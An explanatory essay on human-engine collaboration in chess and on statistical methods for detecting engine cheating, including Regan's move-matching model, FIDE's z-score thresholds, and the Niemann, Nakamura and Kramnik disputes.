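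In 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398, won using three computers. They compared the engines' suggestions and looked more closely at positions where the suggestions differed. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

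This tournament is weak evidence that people and machines do better together than either alone, though writers on work and technology have often cited it as proof. The winners played only a modest number of games, and nobody entered the same three computers without the two amateurs, so we can't tell how much the amateurs contributed. Their main skill may have been choosing well between conflicting advice, which experiments with misleading advisers can test more directly. Engines in 2005 also made mistakes that a careful person could catch by comparing several programs, but they have gained hundreds of Elo points since then.

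Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players across ordinary tournaments, "centaur" tournaments for humans with engines, and tournaments between engines. They found that engines made the players' traditional abilities obsolete. People still differed in how well they did with an engine, but skill at ordinary chess did not predict who would do well. This supports Kasparov's remark about process, at least for the period studied, but it doesn't show that a person improves on today's best engine.

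### Correspondence chess with engines

Correspondence chess tests human help under far better conditions, because opponents send their moves online and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, so a player can have an engine search a single position for a week, compare several programs, and choose where to search next.

Correspondence chess players used to win many of their games. Hans Berliner, an American computer scientist, won the world championship final that ended in 1968 with twelve wins and four draws. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and only ten wins in the 33rd final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. All ten wins resulted from the death of the former champion Aleksandr Dronov during the event. The ten players who received them drew all their other games and shared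 the title.

The 17 players each met all the others once, for a total of 136 games. The ten who got a win against Dronov became champions. The other six drew with him and missed the title by half a point. After three years of analysis, the sixteen surviving players had equal scores in their games against each other.

Correspondence players disagree about how to handle draws. In Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, the user Jef Kaan mentions an experimental ICCF tournament for players rated around 2500 that starts from preset openings, as engine tournaments do. Such openings give one side an advantage, so the defender has to work for a draw. Kaan expects that without them all the games would be drawn.

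Another idea is to give draws different values. In the comments on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, readers discuss a "favored draw", which a player with extra material could claim. One reader expected this to lengthen games, since a player a pawn behind in a drawn ending would have to keep going until material was level. Another asked why correspondence chess doesn't ban computers instead.

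A ban on engines would be very hard to enforce because everyone plays from home. ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists even a separate division without engines among the ideas that failed to win a majority in the Rules Committee.

The ICCF has adjusted its qualification rules somewhat. Under the rules in force since January 2026, players can qualify by scoring at least 50 per cent in a sufficiently strong European or Rest of the World final, which a player can do by drawing every game. Some games end early because players may claim a result that a tablebase proves.

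### Has the human contribution disappeared?

The results of the 33rd final suggest that people no longer add anything to engines. Nobody won a game in almost three years, which would be unlikely if a player could reliably find better moves than the engine. The reader who proposed banning computers thought that engines already play correspondence games flawlessly, in which case a person who overrides the engine can only make things worse.

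However, a human could add something to an engine's play and still have almost no effect on the results, because draws hide small differences in strength. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, two sides that never make a losing mistake will draw every game, even if one of them plays slightly better. If the stronger side wins one game in 100 and draws the rest, it scores 50.5 per cent, which by the Elo formula is a lead of about 3.5 points.

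Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, offers some evidence that the human contribution has moved to choosing what to analyse. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he writes that strong neural-network engines changed everything. For his game against Sergey Osipov in the world final, he chose a line of the Vienna opening because Osipov had previously handled it inaccurately and because it let Edwards manoeuvre his pieces for a long time behind fixed pawns. An ordinary engine search wouldn't account for Osipov's past inaccuracies, because it looks for the best move against a perfect opponent. The second reason fits the weakness of engines in blocked positions such as fortresses.

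Edwards's success doesn't prove that these choices mattered, since he also had good engines and a lot of patience. Programmers can also automate part of the work. A program could search a database for an opponent's weak openings, and Leela already has a setting, called contempt, that makes it avoid simple draws against weaker opponents. If such tools can choose what to analyse as well as Edwards did, humans will lose that advantage too.

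People clearly still add something in ordinary tournaments, where players can't use engines during games. Stockfish can evaluate the Modern Defence, but its evaluation doesn't show whether Gukesh will remember his analysis or whether being two points behind justifies the risk. In correspondence chess, both players can use engines and neither needs to remember anything. To find out whether a person still helps there, researchers would have to run hundreds of games from unbalanced openings between an engine alone and the same engine guided by an expert, with equal computing time for both.

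## How can agreement with an engine reveal cheating?

Consulting an engine is allowed in correspondence chess but is cheating in almost all other chess. A cheat can hide a phone or an earpiece, but anyone can later compare the cheat's moves with an engine's. The comparison is hard to interpret because honest tournament players also choose the engine's first choice about half the time.

### The accusation against Kramnik

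At the 2006 world championship, Veselin Topalov's team accused his opponent, Vladimir Kramnik, of consulting an engine in his private bathroom, and Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest. After the sixth game, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, published a list of how often Kramnik's moves had matched the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. In the second game the match rate was above 80 per cent, according to ChessBase (2022), which names the engine as Rybka. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an International Master, confirmed the figure. But many of the matching moves were forced, and without them Kramnik's match rate was normal.

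Suppose a player makes 40 moves and 20 of them are forced, for example because only one move recaptures a lost piece. Any strong player finds all 20. If the player also matches the engine on 12 of the other 20, the match rate is 80 per cent for the whole game but only 60 per cent for the moves that involved a real choice.

Goldowsky, in *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, lists other details that Danailov's press release did not give, such as how long Fritz had searched each position and how often top grandmasters normally match it. Search time matters because an engine's first choice often changes as it searches. Regan (2025), writing for tournament officials in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, warns that accusers may count a move as a match if the engine preferred it at any point in its search, or may pick out a stretch of the game after seeing that it contains many matches.

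How often a player's moves match an engine's must be compared with a baseline that accounts for the positions played. Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, found that when Mikhail Tal and Anatoly Karpov shared first place at Montreal in 1979, Tal had the highest match rate in the tournament, 61.6 per cent, and Karpov the lowest, 49.9. About half of the gap came from the positions they reached, since Regan's model predicted 56.8 per cent for Tal and 51.0 for Karpov. At a tournament in 2012, Le Quang Liem scored only 3½ out of 9 but had a match rate of 69.1 per cent, so a rule that punished everyone above 65 per cent would have punished him.

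### Regan's model

Regan therefore uses a model to estimate how likely an honest player of a given strength is to choose each legal move in every position. Regan and Haworth published the first version in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). The model uses an engine's evaluations of the legal moves and no other information about the position, such as threats or sacrifices.

The model first measures how much worse each move is than the best one. It doesn't simply subtract the evaluations, because people take less notice of a pawn when one side is already far ahead. If *v* is a move's evaluation in pawns from the player's point of view, the model converts it to

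f(v) = ln(1 + v) if v is zero or more, and −ln(1 + |v|) if v is negative

The gap between the best move and move *i* is then

δ<sub>i</sub> = f(v<sub>1</sub>) − f(v<sub>i</sub>)

A move that lowers the evaluation from 0 to −1 has a δ of 0.69. A move that lowers it from +4 to +3 is also a drop of one pawn, but its δ is only 0.22. Regan and Haworth chose this scale after examining more than 150,000 games, because it made players' average errors about equally large whether they were ahead, behind or level.

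The chance of each move follows from its gap. If p<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the player chooses the best move, then

p<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>1</sub><sup>α</sup>, where α = exp((δ<sub>i</sub>/s)<sup>c</sup>)

A move as good as the best one has a gap of zero, so the exponent α is 1 and the two moves are equally likely. As the gap grows, α grows too, and because p<sub>1</sub> is less than 1, the move becomes less likely. The chances of all legal moves must add up to 1, which determines p<sub>1</sub>.

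The numbers *s* and *c* describe the player. Regan calls *s* the sensitivity. It is the gap at which α reaches about 2.7, so a smaller *s* means a more sensitive player, one who distinguishes between moves that are almost equally good. The consistency, *c*, controls how steeply the exponent rises beyond that point. A player with a high *c* seldom makes very bad moves.

Suppose that a position has only three legal moves, with evaluations of 0.00, −0.10 and −0.50. Regan and Haworth's values of *s* and *c* for players rated 2700 and 1600 give these chances:

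| Evaluation | δ | α for a 2700 player | Chance, 2700 player | Chance, 1600 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 59% |
| −0.10 | 0.095 | 3.0 | 31% | 31% |
| −0.50 | 0.405 | 10.0 | 2% | 10% |

The weaker player is five times as likely to choose the worst move. If there are only two legal moves and the second loses three pawns' worth of material from an even position, the chance of finding the best move rises to 96 per cent for the stronger player and 85 per cent for the weaker one. This is how the model allows for forced moves like Kramnik's.

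Like Barthelemy's formula for difficulty, the model treats a move that is far better than the rest as easy to find, even if it is deeply hidden. Regan has since added a third parameter, *h*, related to how deeply a player thinks. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) still lists better estimates of difficulty among the improvements he wants to make.

### Fitting the model to ratings

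Regan and Haworth fitted *s* and *c* to tournament games between players with similar ratings. In the 2700 group, for example, both players were rated within 10 points of 2700. Rybka 3 searched each position 13 half-moves deep and evaluated up to 50 moves. The researchers left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. They then looked for the values of *s* and *c* that made the predicted chances best fit the moves people had played.

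*Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, a later paper by Regan and Biswas, uses a simpler method. It solves two equations for the two unknowns, *s* and *c*, so that the model's predicted match rate and average error equal the actual ones.

The table shows some of Regan and Haworth's results for games from 2006 to 2009.

| Rating | s | c | Predicted match rate | Actual match rate |
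|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% |

By the Elo formula, a player rated 2700 should score more than 99 per cent against one rated 1600, yet their match rates with the engine differ by only 13 percentage points. A few dozen moves are therefore weak evidence of a player's strength. The model predicts slightly too many matches for weaker players. This favours anyone accused, because it makes a high match rate look less unusual.

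### Intrinsic Performance Ratings

The same model can turn a set of moves into a rating without using the results of the games. Regan calls this an Intrinsic Performance Rating, or IPR. He fits *s* and *c* to the player's moves, then calculates the average error that a player with these values would make in a fixed set of positions from world championship games. Because every player gets the same positions, someone who had a series of quiet games gains no advantage. Regan and Biswas convert the average error, on the same compressed scale as δ, into a rating with

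IPR = 3475 − 13,896 × average error

An expected error of 0.0561 gives an IPR of about 2695, and an error of 0.0917 gives about 2200. The formula implies that perfect play has a rating of 3475. But that figure is specific to this fit, which used Rybka's evaluations, and engines on other rating lists have since passed 3500.

Regan and Biswas calculated IPRs for the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012. The IPRs averaged 2739 and the players' ratings averaged 2741, even though they had fitted the model to weaker players' tournament games. In the disputed 2006 match, Kramnik had an IPR of 2727 and a rating of 2743, while Topalov had an IPR of 2754 and a rating of 2813. Neither played above his rating over the whole match, which fits Regan's verdict on the second game.

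The IPR is too imprecise to prove that anyone cheated. Even with 445 moves, the two-standard-deviation range around Kramnik's IPR is 2575 to 2879. In 2012 Viswanathan Anand, rated 2791, had an IPR of 2987 over 249 moves, higher than anyone's official rating has ever been. Regan told Goldowsky that the IPR has no "forensic standing", and he uses the z-score for accusations of cheating.

### From matches to a z-score

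A z-score compares a player's matches with the number that the model predicts from the player's rating. The model gives a chance *m* of a match for each move. Adding these chances gives the expected number of matches. A single yes-or-no event with chance *m* has a variance of m(1 − m), and the variances of independent events also add up. So

expected matches = sum of m

standard deviation = √(sum of m(1 − m))

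z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

Suppose a player makes 200 moves, each with a 0.55 chance of matching the engine's choice. The expected number of matches is 110, the variance is 200 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5, and the standard deviation is about 7.0. If the player matches the engine 140 times, which is 30 more than expected, z is 30/7.0, or about 4.3. On the bell curve, an honest player would do this well about once in 98,000 tries.

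The result would be quite different if many moves were nearly forced. If 80 of the 200 moves each had a 0.95 chance of a match and the other 120 each had a 0.45 chance, the expected number of matches would be 130 and the standard deviation about 5.8. The same 140 matches would then give a z of only 1.7.

These figures are still too high, because moves in the same game aren't independent. A player following a plan that the engine also rates highly may match it several times in a row, so the 200 moves contain fewer than 200 separate decisions. Regan and Biswas suggest multiplying the standard deviation by 1.15. In the example with equal chances, this raises it from 7.0 to 8.1 and lowers z from 4.3 to 3.7. An honest player reaches the lower value about once in 9,700 tries, ten times as often as the higher one. The correction is equivalent to counting the 200 moves as about 151. *Statistical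 Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) reduces z by 10 to 15 per cent for the same reason.

Match counts are one of three tests in the current system. Another counts moves that the engine rates equal to its first choice, so a player doesn't lose credit when two moves tie. The third measures the average gap between the player's moves and the best move, which can expose a cheat who avoids the engine's first choice but keeps playing its second or third. Regan combines the results into one z-score.

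Regan checked the system on millions of randomised trials, using artificial players assembled from existing games, to make sure that z-scores from honest play follow the bell curve. Referees reviewed Regan and Haworth's paper before publication, but Time reported in 2022 that nobody had formally peer-reviewed the detection method. Richard L. Smith, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, told the magazine he thought the approach was sound and fairly conservative.

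The z-score also depends on an accurate rating. If a young player rated 2200 has improved to 2400, Regan and Haworth's fits predict a match rate about 3 percentage points higher than for a 2200 player. This adds about 0.7 to z over 200 moves and 1.4 over 800, so more games make the error worse. Many young players' ratings fell behind their strength during the pandemic, when there were few official tournaments, and Regan has had to estimate how much they had improved.

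Home preparation can also make an honest player's moves match an engine's. Regan removes opening moves that players already know from earlier games, but a player may have analysed a new line with an engine the night before, and that line may not appear in any database.

### Why a high z-score is not enough

About one in 31,574 honest performances reaches a z of 4 by chance. Regan counts almost 100,000 performances a year in official tournaments with prizes, so even if nobody cheated, about three should reach 4. In that case, if officials tested everyone and accused only those three, every accusation would be false.

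The probability that a player with a high z-score cheated therefore depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in over-the-board chess (games played in person), compared with one in 50 to 200 online. The table assumes a million performances, with one cheat in 10,000 over the board and one in 100 online.

| Setting and threshold | Cheats | Honest players above the threshold | Odds of cheating if all cheats exceed it | Odds if a tenth of them do |
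|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the board, z = 4 | 100 | 32 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Over the board, z = 5 | 100 | 0.3 | 350 to 1 | 35 to 1 |
| Online, z = 4.25 | 10,000 | 11 | 950 to 1 | 95 to 1 |

Regan argues that the share of cheats the test catches makes no difference, because a less sensitive test would also be less likely to flag an honest player who had a brilliant tournament. But if honest z-scores follow the bell curve, the number of honest players above the threshold does not depend on how many cheats the test misses. In over-the-board play, a z of 5 gives odds of at least 100 to 1 that a player cheated only if the test catches more than about 29 per cent of cheats. It may catch fewer, since people who use an engine sparingly are hard to detect.

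Other evidence can make up for a lower z-score if it is rare among honest players. Regan describes a player with a z of 3.29 who wore a heavy sweater, which could hide a device, in hot June weather. If ten honest players a year dress like that, and one in 2,000 reaches such a score, the combination should occur by chance once in 200 years. But officials who keep a list of ten such oddities should expect a false alarm every 20 years. Green shoes might have been just as rare with that score, but they would not be evidence of cheating, because they have nothing to do with it and would have been chosen after the fact.

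### The thresholds in FIDE's rules

Regan uses a simpler screening test to decide which players to examine more closely. It compares how often a player's moves match the engine's, and the player's average error, with broad averages for the player's rating. The result is put on a scale where 50 is expected and 5 points are one standard deviation. Results can be ready within an hour of the end of play. The full test takes hours per game because it calculates the chances for every position. It often gives a lower result than the screening test because many of the flagged players had forcing positions.

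FIDE, the international chess federation, sets the thresholds for using the full test as evidence. The table combines those thresholds, from its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), with Regan's advice on screening.

| Use | Threshold | How often honest play reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiters watch a player more closely | Screening score of 65 | 1 in 750 |
| Arbiters can request the full test | Screening score above 70 | 1 in 30,000 |
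| The test supports other evidence | z = 2.50 | 1 in 161 |
| The test stands alone, online | z = 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 |
| The test stands alone, over the board | z = 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million |

In 2013 Regan proposed that statistics alone should be enough to prove cheating when the z-score is above 5, or perhaps 4.75 or 4.5. FIDE chose 5 for games at the board and a lower threshold for online games, where cheating is more common. Both thresholds were already in FIDE's *Anti-Cheating Regulations* (2022). FIDE aims for odds between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, which is how it interprets "comfortable satisfaction", the standard of proof used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

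A z-score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE opens disciplinary proceedings, the player has to prove innocence. This is a heavy burden, because an honest player with an unusually good run may have no evidence except the games themselves. But a high z-score doesn't lead to an automatic ban. A panel of up to three people investigates, FIDE's Fair Play Commission votes on its report, and a separate ethics commission judges the case. FIDE's managing director told Time in 2022 that the federation had never punished anyone on statistics alone. FIDE also rejects complaints based only on the unsupported assumption that somebody is playing too well for their rating.

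Officials usually have evidence besides the statistics. Borislav Ivanov, a Bulgarian player rated around 2200, beat four grandmasters at a tournament in Croatia in 2012. Goldowsky reports that Regan calculated a z of 5.09 for him, and that Ivanov later refused to let officials inspect his shoes. The Bulgarian federation suspended him for four months, citing both the statistics and the refusal. Searches have since become routine at top events. At the 2026 Candidates tournament, officials scanned players on entry and monitored signals coming into the hall, according to The Indian Express' *Hikaru Nakamura’s complaints about anti-cheating measures at Candidates*.

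### What playing sites can see

Chess websites can't search players for hidden devices, but they record much that a tournament hall doesn't. Chess.com told Time that it had 20 people working on fair play, and that it looked at how long players take between moves and whether they switch to another window. In its 2022 report on the grandmaster Hans Niemann, the company said it also compares players' time use with the difficulty of their moves, and their results with their known strength.

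Timing helps reveal cheating because honest players usually vary their pace. They recapture a piece at once and think for a while when several moves look good. A cheat who copies every move from another screen may take about six seconds each time. A steady rhythm is evidence that match rates don't provide, though it isn't proof, since some people play that way. Regan's model doesn't use timing yet, partly because many tournament games have no record of the time per move.

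A site can combine the two kinds of evidence. If moves and behaviour each give a z-score and the two are independent, Regan uses

z = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) / √2

Two scores of 3.5 then combine to about 4.95, which an honest player reaches once in about 2.7 million tries. But the two scores may be correlated even in honest play, perhaps because players in good form also move at a steadier pace. With a correlation of 0.3, the combined score falls to 4.3, which an honest player reaches about once in 140,000 tries.

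Lichess discloses more than Chess.com. It publishes the source code of its site and of Irwin, a neural network that looks for suspicious patterns in engine evaluations and move times and refers accounts to human moderators. To measure how often the system is wrong, outsiders would also need the trained network and a set of players whose honesty was known from other evidence.

The main argument for keeping detection methods secret is that cheaters would adapt if they knew them. Someone with a copy of a detector could run their games through it and limit their cheating to stay below its threshold. Even a list of the warning signs would help cheaters, since anyone who knows that a site records when players switch windows can run the engine on a phone instead.

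Secrecy also makes it hard for an accused player to find a mistake in the analysis, and for anyone else to judge the site's claims. Danny Rensch of Chess.com told Time that his company's system is "by far the best in the world", a claim outsiders cannot check. Regan publishes his equations and keeps his model simple so that he can explain it, although he says this makes it less sensitive. A site could keep its methods private and still let an independent tester run the detector on two sets of games, one from honest players under supervision and one from volunteers told to cheat. Publishing the resulting error rates would give cheats little help.

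### Why match rates are harder to read in Go

Regan's equation isn't specific to chess, and it could use KataGo's score lead in place of a chess evaluation. But a Go player often has many good moves, especially in the opening. If five moves are equally good, an honest expert will match the engine's first choice about one time in five. A cheat who uses a different version of KataGo from the investigator's, or gives it more playouts, may not match the investigator's engine much more often. Repeated matches in such positions would be strong evidence, but only if the investigator used the same program and settings as the cheat.

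In close fights in Go, both players may have to answer a long series of threats with the only move that saves their stones, so any strong player will match the engine throughout, even without cheating. These sequences can also make consecutive moves more dependent on each other in Go than in chess, so the correction of 1.15 that Regan and Biswas found for chess may be too small for Go.

Regan's model is also difficult to use with KataGo because it requires a reliable value for every reasonable move, and KataGo gives most of its playouts to a few moves it rates highly and barely examines the rest. An investigator would have to make KataGo search the other moves separately.

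Honest players' normal standard of play has also changed faster in Go than in chess. Regan and Haworth found that chess players with the same rating chose moves of about the same quality in the late 1970s as in 2006 to 2009. Go professionals began to match engines' moves much more often after 2017, because they had studied the engines' openings. A model fitted to games from 2016 would make many of today's honest professionals look like cheats.

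## Where does statistical detection fail, and what happens when it is misused?

Comparing a player's moves with an engine's works best against people who cheat on many moves. A player who takes help once or twice a game barely changes the totals used to calculate a z-score. The same statistics can make an honest player look guilty if the accuser chooses the games, the engine or the way of counting after seeing the results.

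### A few engine moves in a game

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much such rare help improves results. He had two copies of Stockfish play each other, both weakened to a rating of 1500, which he compares to a person who has moved beyond beginner level. Stockfish at its strongest setting analyzed each game and could replace one or two of White's moves. The table gives White's average score, and its last column is calculated with the Elo formula.

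| Help for White | Average score | Equivalent rating advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 10 points |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 | 151 points |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 | 266 points |

Each average covers a million games, so luck hardly affects it. One engine move at a random point left the score at 0.512, no better than without help, so most of the gain came from the timing.

People would gain less, because they are worse at winning from good positions. In Lichess games between players rated about 1500, Keren found that players with an expected score of 0.70 at move 30 went on to average 0.61, while the weakened engine averaged 0.72 from such positions. Over all the positions he compared, the gap was about 0.08. He subtracts this from the one-move result to get 0.63 for humans, which would still be worth about 80 Elo points.

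That figure is a rough guess, because the experiment used weakened engines instead of people, and they make different mistakes. It is also a poor guide to grandmasters. They blunder less often than players rated 1500, so a helper has fewer chances to rescue them, but they are better at winning once they have an advantage.

A few engine moves per game are very hard to detect with a z-score. Suppose a player makes 360 moves in a nine-game tournament, Regan's model gives each move a 0.55 chance of matching the engine, and the player copies two engine moves per game. The player would have matched on about ten of those 18 moves anyway, so the help adds about eight matches. With Regan and Biswas's correction for dependent moves, the standard deviation is about 10.9 matches, so z rises by about 0.75. More than a fifth of honest players would have a z-score at least that high by chance. It would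 take about 45 such tournaments for the combined z-score to reach FIDE's threshold of 5, and by then the player's rating would have risen, so the model would predict more matches.

Regan's test of average error may react more strongly, because a single engine move can prevent a large mistake. But engine help is most useful for finding a hidden winning move, and such a move looks less suspicious than it should because his model treats it as easy to find.

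### A test that follows the order of moves

*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) looks for information that is lost in totals. If a player matches the engine on 22 of 40 moves, the z-score is the same whether those matches came in the easiest positions or the hardest. A cheat could get engine help in difficult positions, play slightly worse elsewhere, and still have an ordinary match rate.

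Turk and Polson record two numbers for each move. The difficulty of the position, *c*, depends on how far apart the engine's evaluations of the leading moves are. The quality of the move, *q*, is higher the less the move loses by the engine's evaluation. With *t* numbering the moves, they calculate

area = ½ × sum of (c<sub>t−1</sub> × q<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub> × q<sub>t−1</sub>)

The area is positive if good moves tend to come just after difficult positions. In the model, honest players play worse as soon as a position is hard, and their areas average roughly zero. The full test uses six such areas, which also involve the move number and a running count of engine matches.

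The delay in this formula is a problem because a cheat would normally use the engine's move in the difficult position itself. Suppose that one position has a difficulty of 1, the positions around it have 0, and the player makes a single good move with a quality of 1. The area is +½ if the good move comes one step after the difficult position, −½ if it comes one step before, and 0 if it comes in the difficult position. The other five areas may pick up some of the help in that last case. But Turk and Polson tested their method on simulated cheats whose moves improve one step late, which is exactly the pattern the formula detects.

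Their second idea could also be used with other measures. Officials who keep testing an honest player will eventually get a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest players, 50 independent tests will flag 39 per cent of them at least once. Turk and Polson instead keep a running score that starts at 1. After each game they calculate *p*, the share of honest games that look at least as unusual, and multiply the score by a factor that depends on *p*. An ordinary game with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies the score by 0.64, and an unusual one with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies it by 4.45. They flag the player if the score reaches 100.

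For an honest player, the average factor is at most 1, so the score behaves like the money of a gambler with no edge, who has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever turning £1 into £100. Officials can therefore check the score after every game and stop whenever they like without raising the chance of ever flagging a given honest player above 1 per cent.

The guarantee holds for each player separately, so among 1,000 honest players officials might still flag ten. Turk and Polson suggest averaging the scores of many players, which keeps the chance of a false alarm for the whole group at 1 per cent, but a high average would not show whose play was unusual. The guarantee also requires an accurate picture of the player's honest games. A teenager who has improved since those games could trigger an alarm without cheating.

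All the players in the published tests were simulated. Turk and Polson ran 400 matches of up to 60 games at each level of help. They flagged none of the honest players, 46 per cent of those with moderate help and 98 per cent of those with the strongest help. They call the weakest help "essentially undetectable" over 60 games. The simulation varies how strongly help affects the moves overall, so it doesn't directly test a cheat who copies one move a game, though one would probably be at least as hard to catch.

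An error rate limit of 1 per cent is also far too loose for a conviction. To match FIDE's required error rate of one in 3.5 million for over-the-board play, the score would have to reach 3.5 million instead of 100. At the rate it grew with the strongest help, this would take about 48 games instead of 15.

### The Niemann affair

In September 2022 the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, then 19, beat Magnus Carlsen with the black pieces at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. Niemann said he had cheated online when he was 12 and 16, but never at the board. Carlsen later wrote that he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

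A month later, Chess.com published a 72-page report saying that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, some of them for prize money and the latest in 2020. The company had analysed his moves and how he played after switching to another window, and it said he had confessed privately in 2020. The report called his rise in over-the-board chess extraordinary but found no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game.

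Regan agreed that Niemann had cheated in several online events, but found no sign of cheating in two years of his over-the-board games. FIDE's investigators later used Regan's analysis and put the number of suspicious online games at between 32 and 55. Outsiders can't work out why Chess.com's figure was so much higher, because the company keeps its methods private.

No match rate could have shown whether Niemann cheated in his game against Carlsen. Suppose that 30 of his moves after the opening could be tested, each with a 0.55 chance of matching the engine's choice. Even if all 30 had matched, the corrected z-score would be only 4.3, below FIDE's threshold for over-the-board play. An ordinary match rate would not have cleared him either, because getting one or two moves from an engine would hardly have changed it.

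Many people tried to judge his games anyway. A widely shared video by the chess master Yosha Iglesias used a ChessBase feature to show that Niemann had matched the engine on every move in several games. But the feature compared his moves with analysis that users had uploaded from many engines. Suppose an honest player has a 55 per cent chance of matching one engine's first choice and an 80 per cent chance of matching at least one of several. The chance of 25 matches in a row is then about one in 3 million with a single engine and one in 265 with several. A player with hundreds of games could easily have a few such runs.

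In October 2022 Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com, Nakamura and others for at least $100 million, claiming defamation and a conspiracy to keep him out of tournaments. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2023. She dismissed the competition-law claims permanently but left him free to bring the defamation claims in state court, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. The parties settled that August. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again and stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

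In December 2023 FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or unfounded accusation. The investigators had found no statistical evidence that Niemann cheated at the board, but Niemann's online cheating gave Carlsen some reason for suspicion.

### Nakamura's winning streak

In 2006 Topalov's team used a match rate to accuse Kramnik. In November 2023 Kramnik became the accuser when he questioned a run of online blitz games in which Nakamura scored 45½ points out of 46. Chess.com investigated and said it found no evidence of cheating.

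Nakamura had played tens of thousands of blitz games on the site, many against much weaker opponents. Suppose he had an 85 per cent chance of winning each game and a 7 per cent chance of drawing it, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 350 points. The chance of scoring at least 45½ in a given 46 games is about one in 370. But 30,000 games contain 652 separate blocks of 46, and the chance that at least one of them is this good is 83 per cent. A streak can also begin in the middle of a block, so the chance of such a streak is even higher.

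In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) accused Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy, which here means mistaking the small chance that an honest player would have such a streak for the chance that Nakamura was honest. Because cheating is so rare among players like Nakamura, they concluded that he was 99.6 per cent likely to be honest despite the streak. But they also criticised his defence that Kramnik had cherry-picked the games. They argued that, under the likelihood principle, only the probability of the observed data under each explanation should count, not what other data Kramnik might have looked at.

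The selection still matters under the likelihood principle. If Kramnik searched the record for the most impressive run, his evidence is that Nakamura's best run was this good, which is quite likely for an honest player. Analyzing all the games would avoid the problem, because it would include the ordinary days on which Nakamura lost.

The same thing happens when someone publishes a table of the players with the most suspicious statistics. Among 1,000 honest players with one z-score each, the highest will typically be about 3.2. A given honest player would score that high only about once in 1,500 tries, but the top entry in the table is the highest of 1,000 scores.

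### Kramnik's campaign and FIDE's ruling

In 2024 Kramnik went on to accuse the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, a popular teacher and commentator, of cheating in online games. Naroditsky denied it. Kramnik also posted statistics that, in his view, cast suspicion on the Czech grandmaster David Navara and several others. Rambler's *Крамник подал апелляцию на решение FIDE о его отстранении* reports that Navara complained to FIDE and said he had needed a psychiatrist's help because of the accusations. In June 2025 Kramnik announced that he had sued Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom for libel.

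Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik files lawsuit against FIDE*, he had spoken in his last broadcast about the severe strain that Kramnik's allegations put on him, and Navara had reported having had suicidal thoughts. Some people on social media blamed Kramnik for Naroditsky's death. Kramnik rejected this and called the criticism a campaign of harassment against him. The strain on both players is well documented, but it doesn't establish what caused Naroditsky's death, and FIDE made no claim about the cause when it announced its later ruling.

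FIDE's management board filed a complaint on 10 November 2025 about Kramnik's conduct since September 2023, according to FIDE's *Decision Case 12 2025 Final* (2026). The federation's Fair Play Commission also complained. In July 2026 FIDE announced that its ethics commission had found Kramnik responsible for violations including cyberbullying, psychological abuse and false or unjustified public accusations. He had also failed to cooperate with the Fair Play Commission's investigation. The ethics commission dismissed other charges, including dishonesty and damage to FIDE's reputation.

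It banned him from FIDE competitions and official roles for two years, with the second year suspended for a three-year probation period, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. It judged how he had made the accusations. It did not decide whether his method for detecting cheats works, because he had not fully disclosed it. It held that suspicions belong in FIDE's confidential procedures, with appropriate evidence, and that publicly naming players before anyone has verified the suspicion exposes them to unjustified harm.

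Kramnik replied that FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns" about cheating, the company World Chess reported. He appealed within FIDE on 9 July. Mail.ru's *Владимир Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию FIDE* quotes his argument that FIDE had denied him key documents and a proper hearing, and had failed to specify or prove the violations. He then took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which has scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to RIA Novosti's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026), so the ban could still change.

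Kramnik has also filed a civil claim against FIDE in Lausanne for 553,400 Swiss francs, about $675,000, for violating his personal rights, as reported in Kommersant's *Владимир Крамник хочет отсудить у FIDE $675 тыс*.

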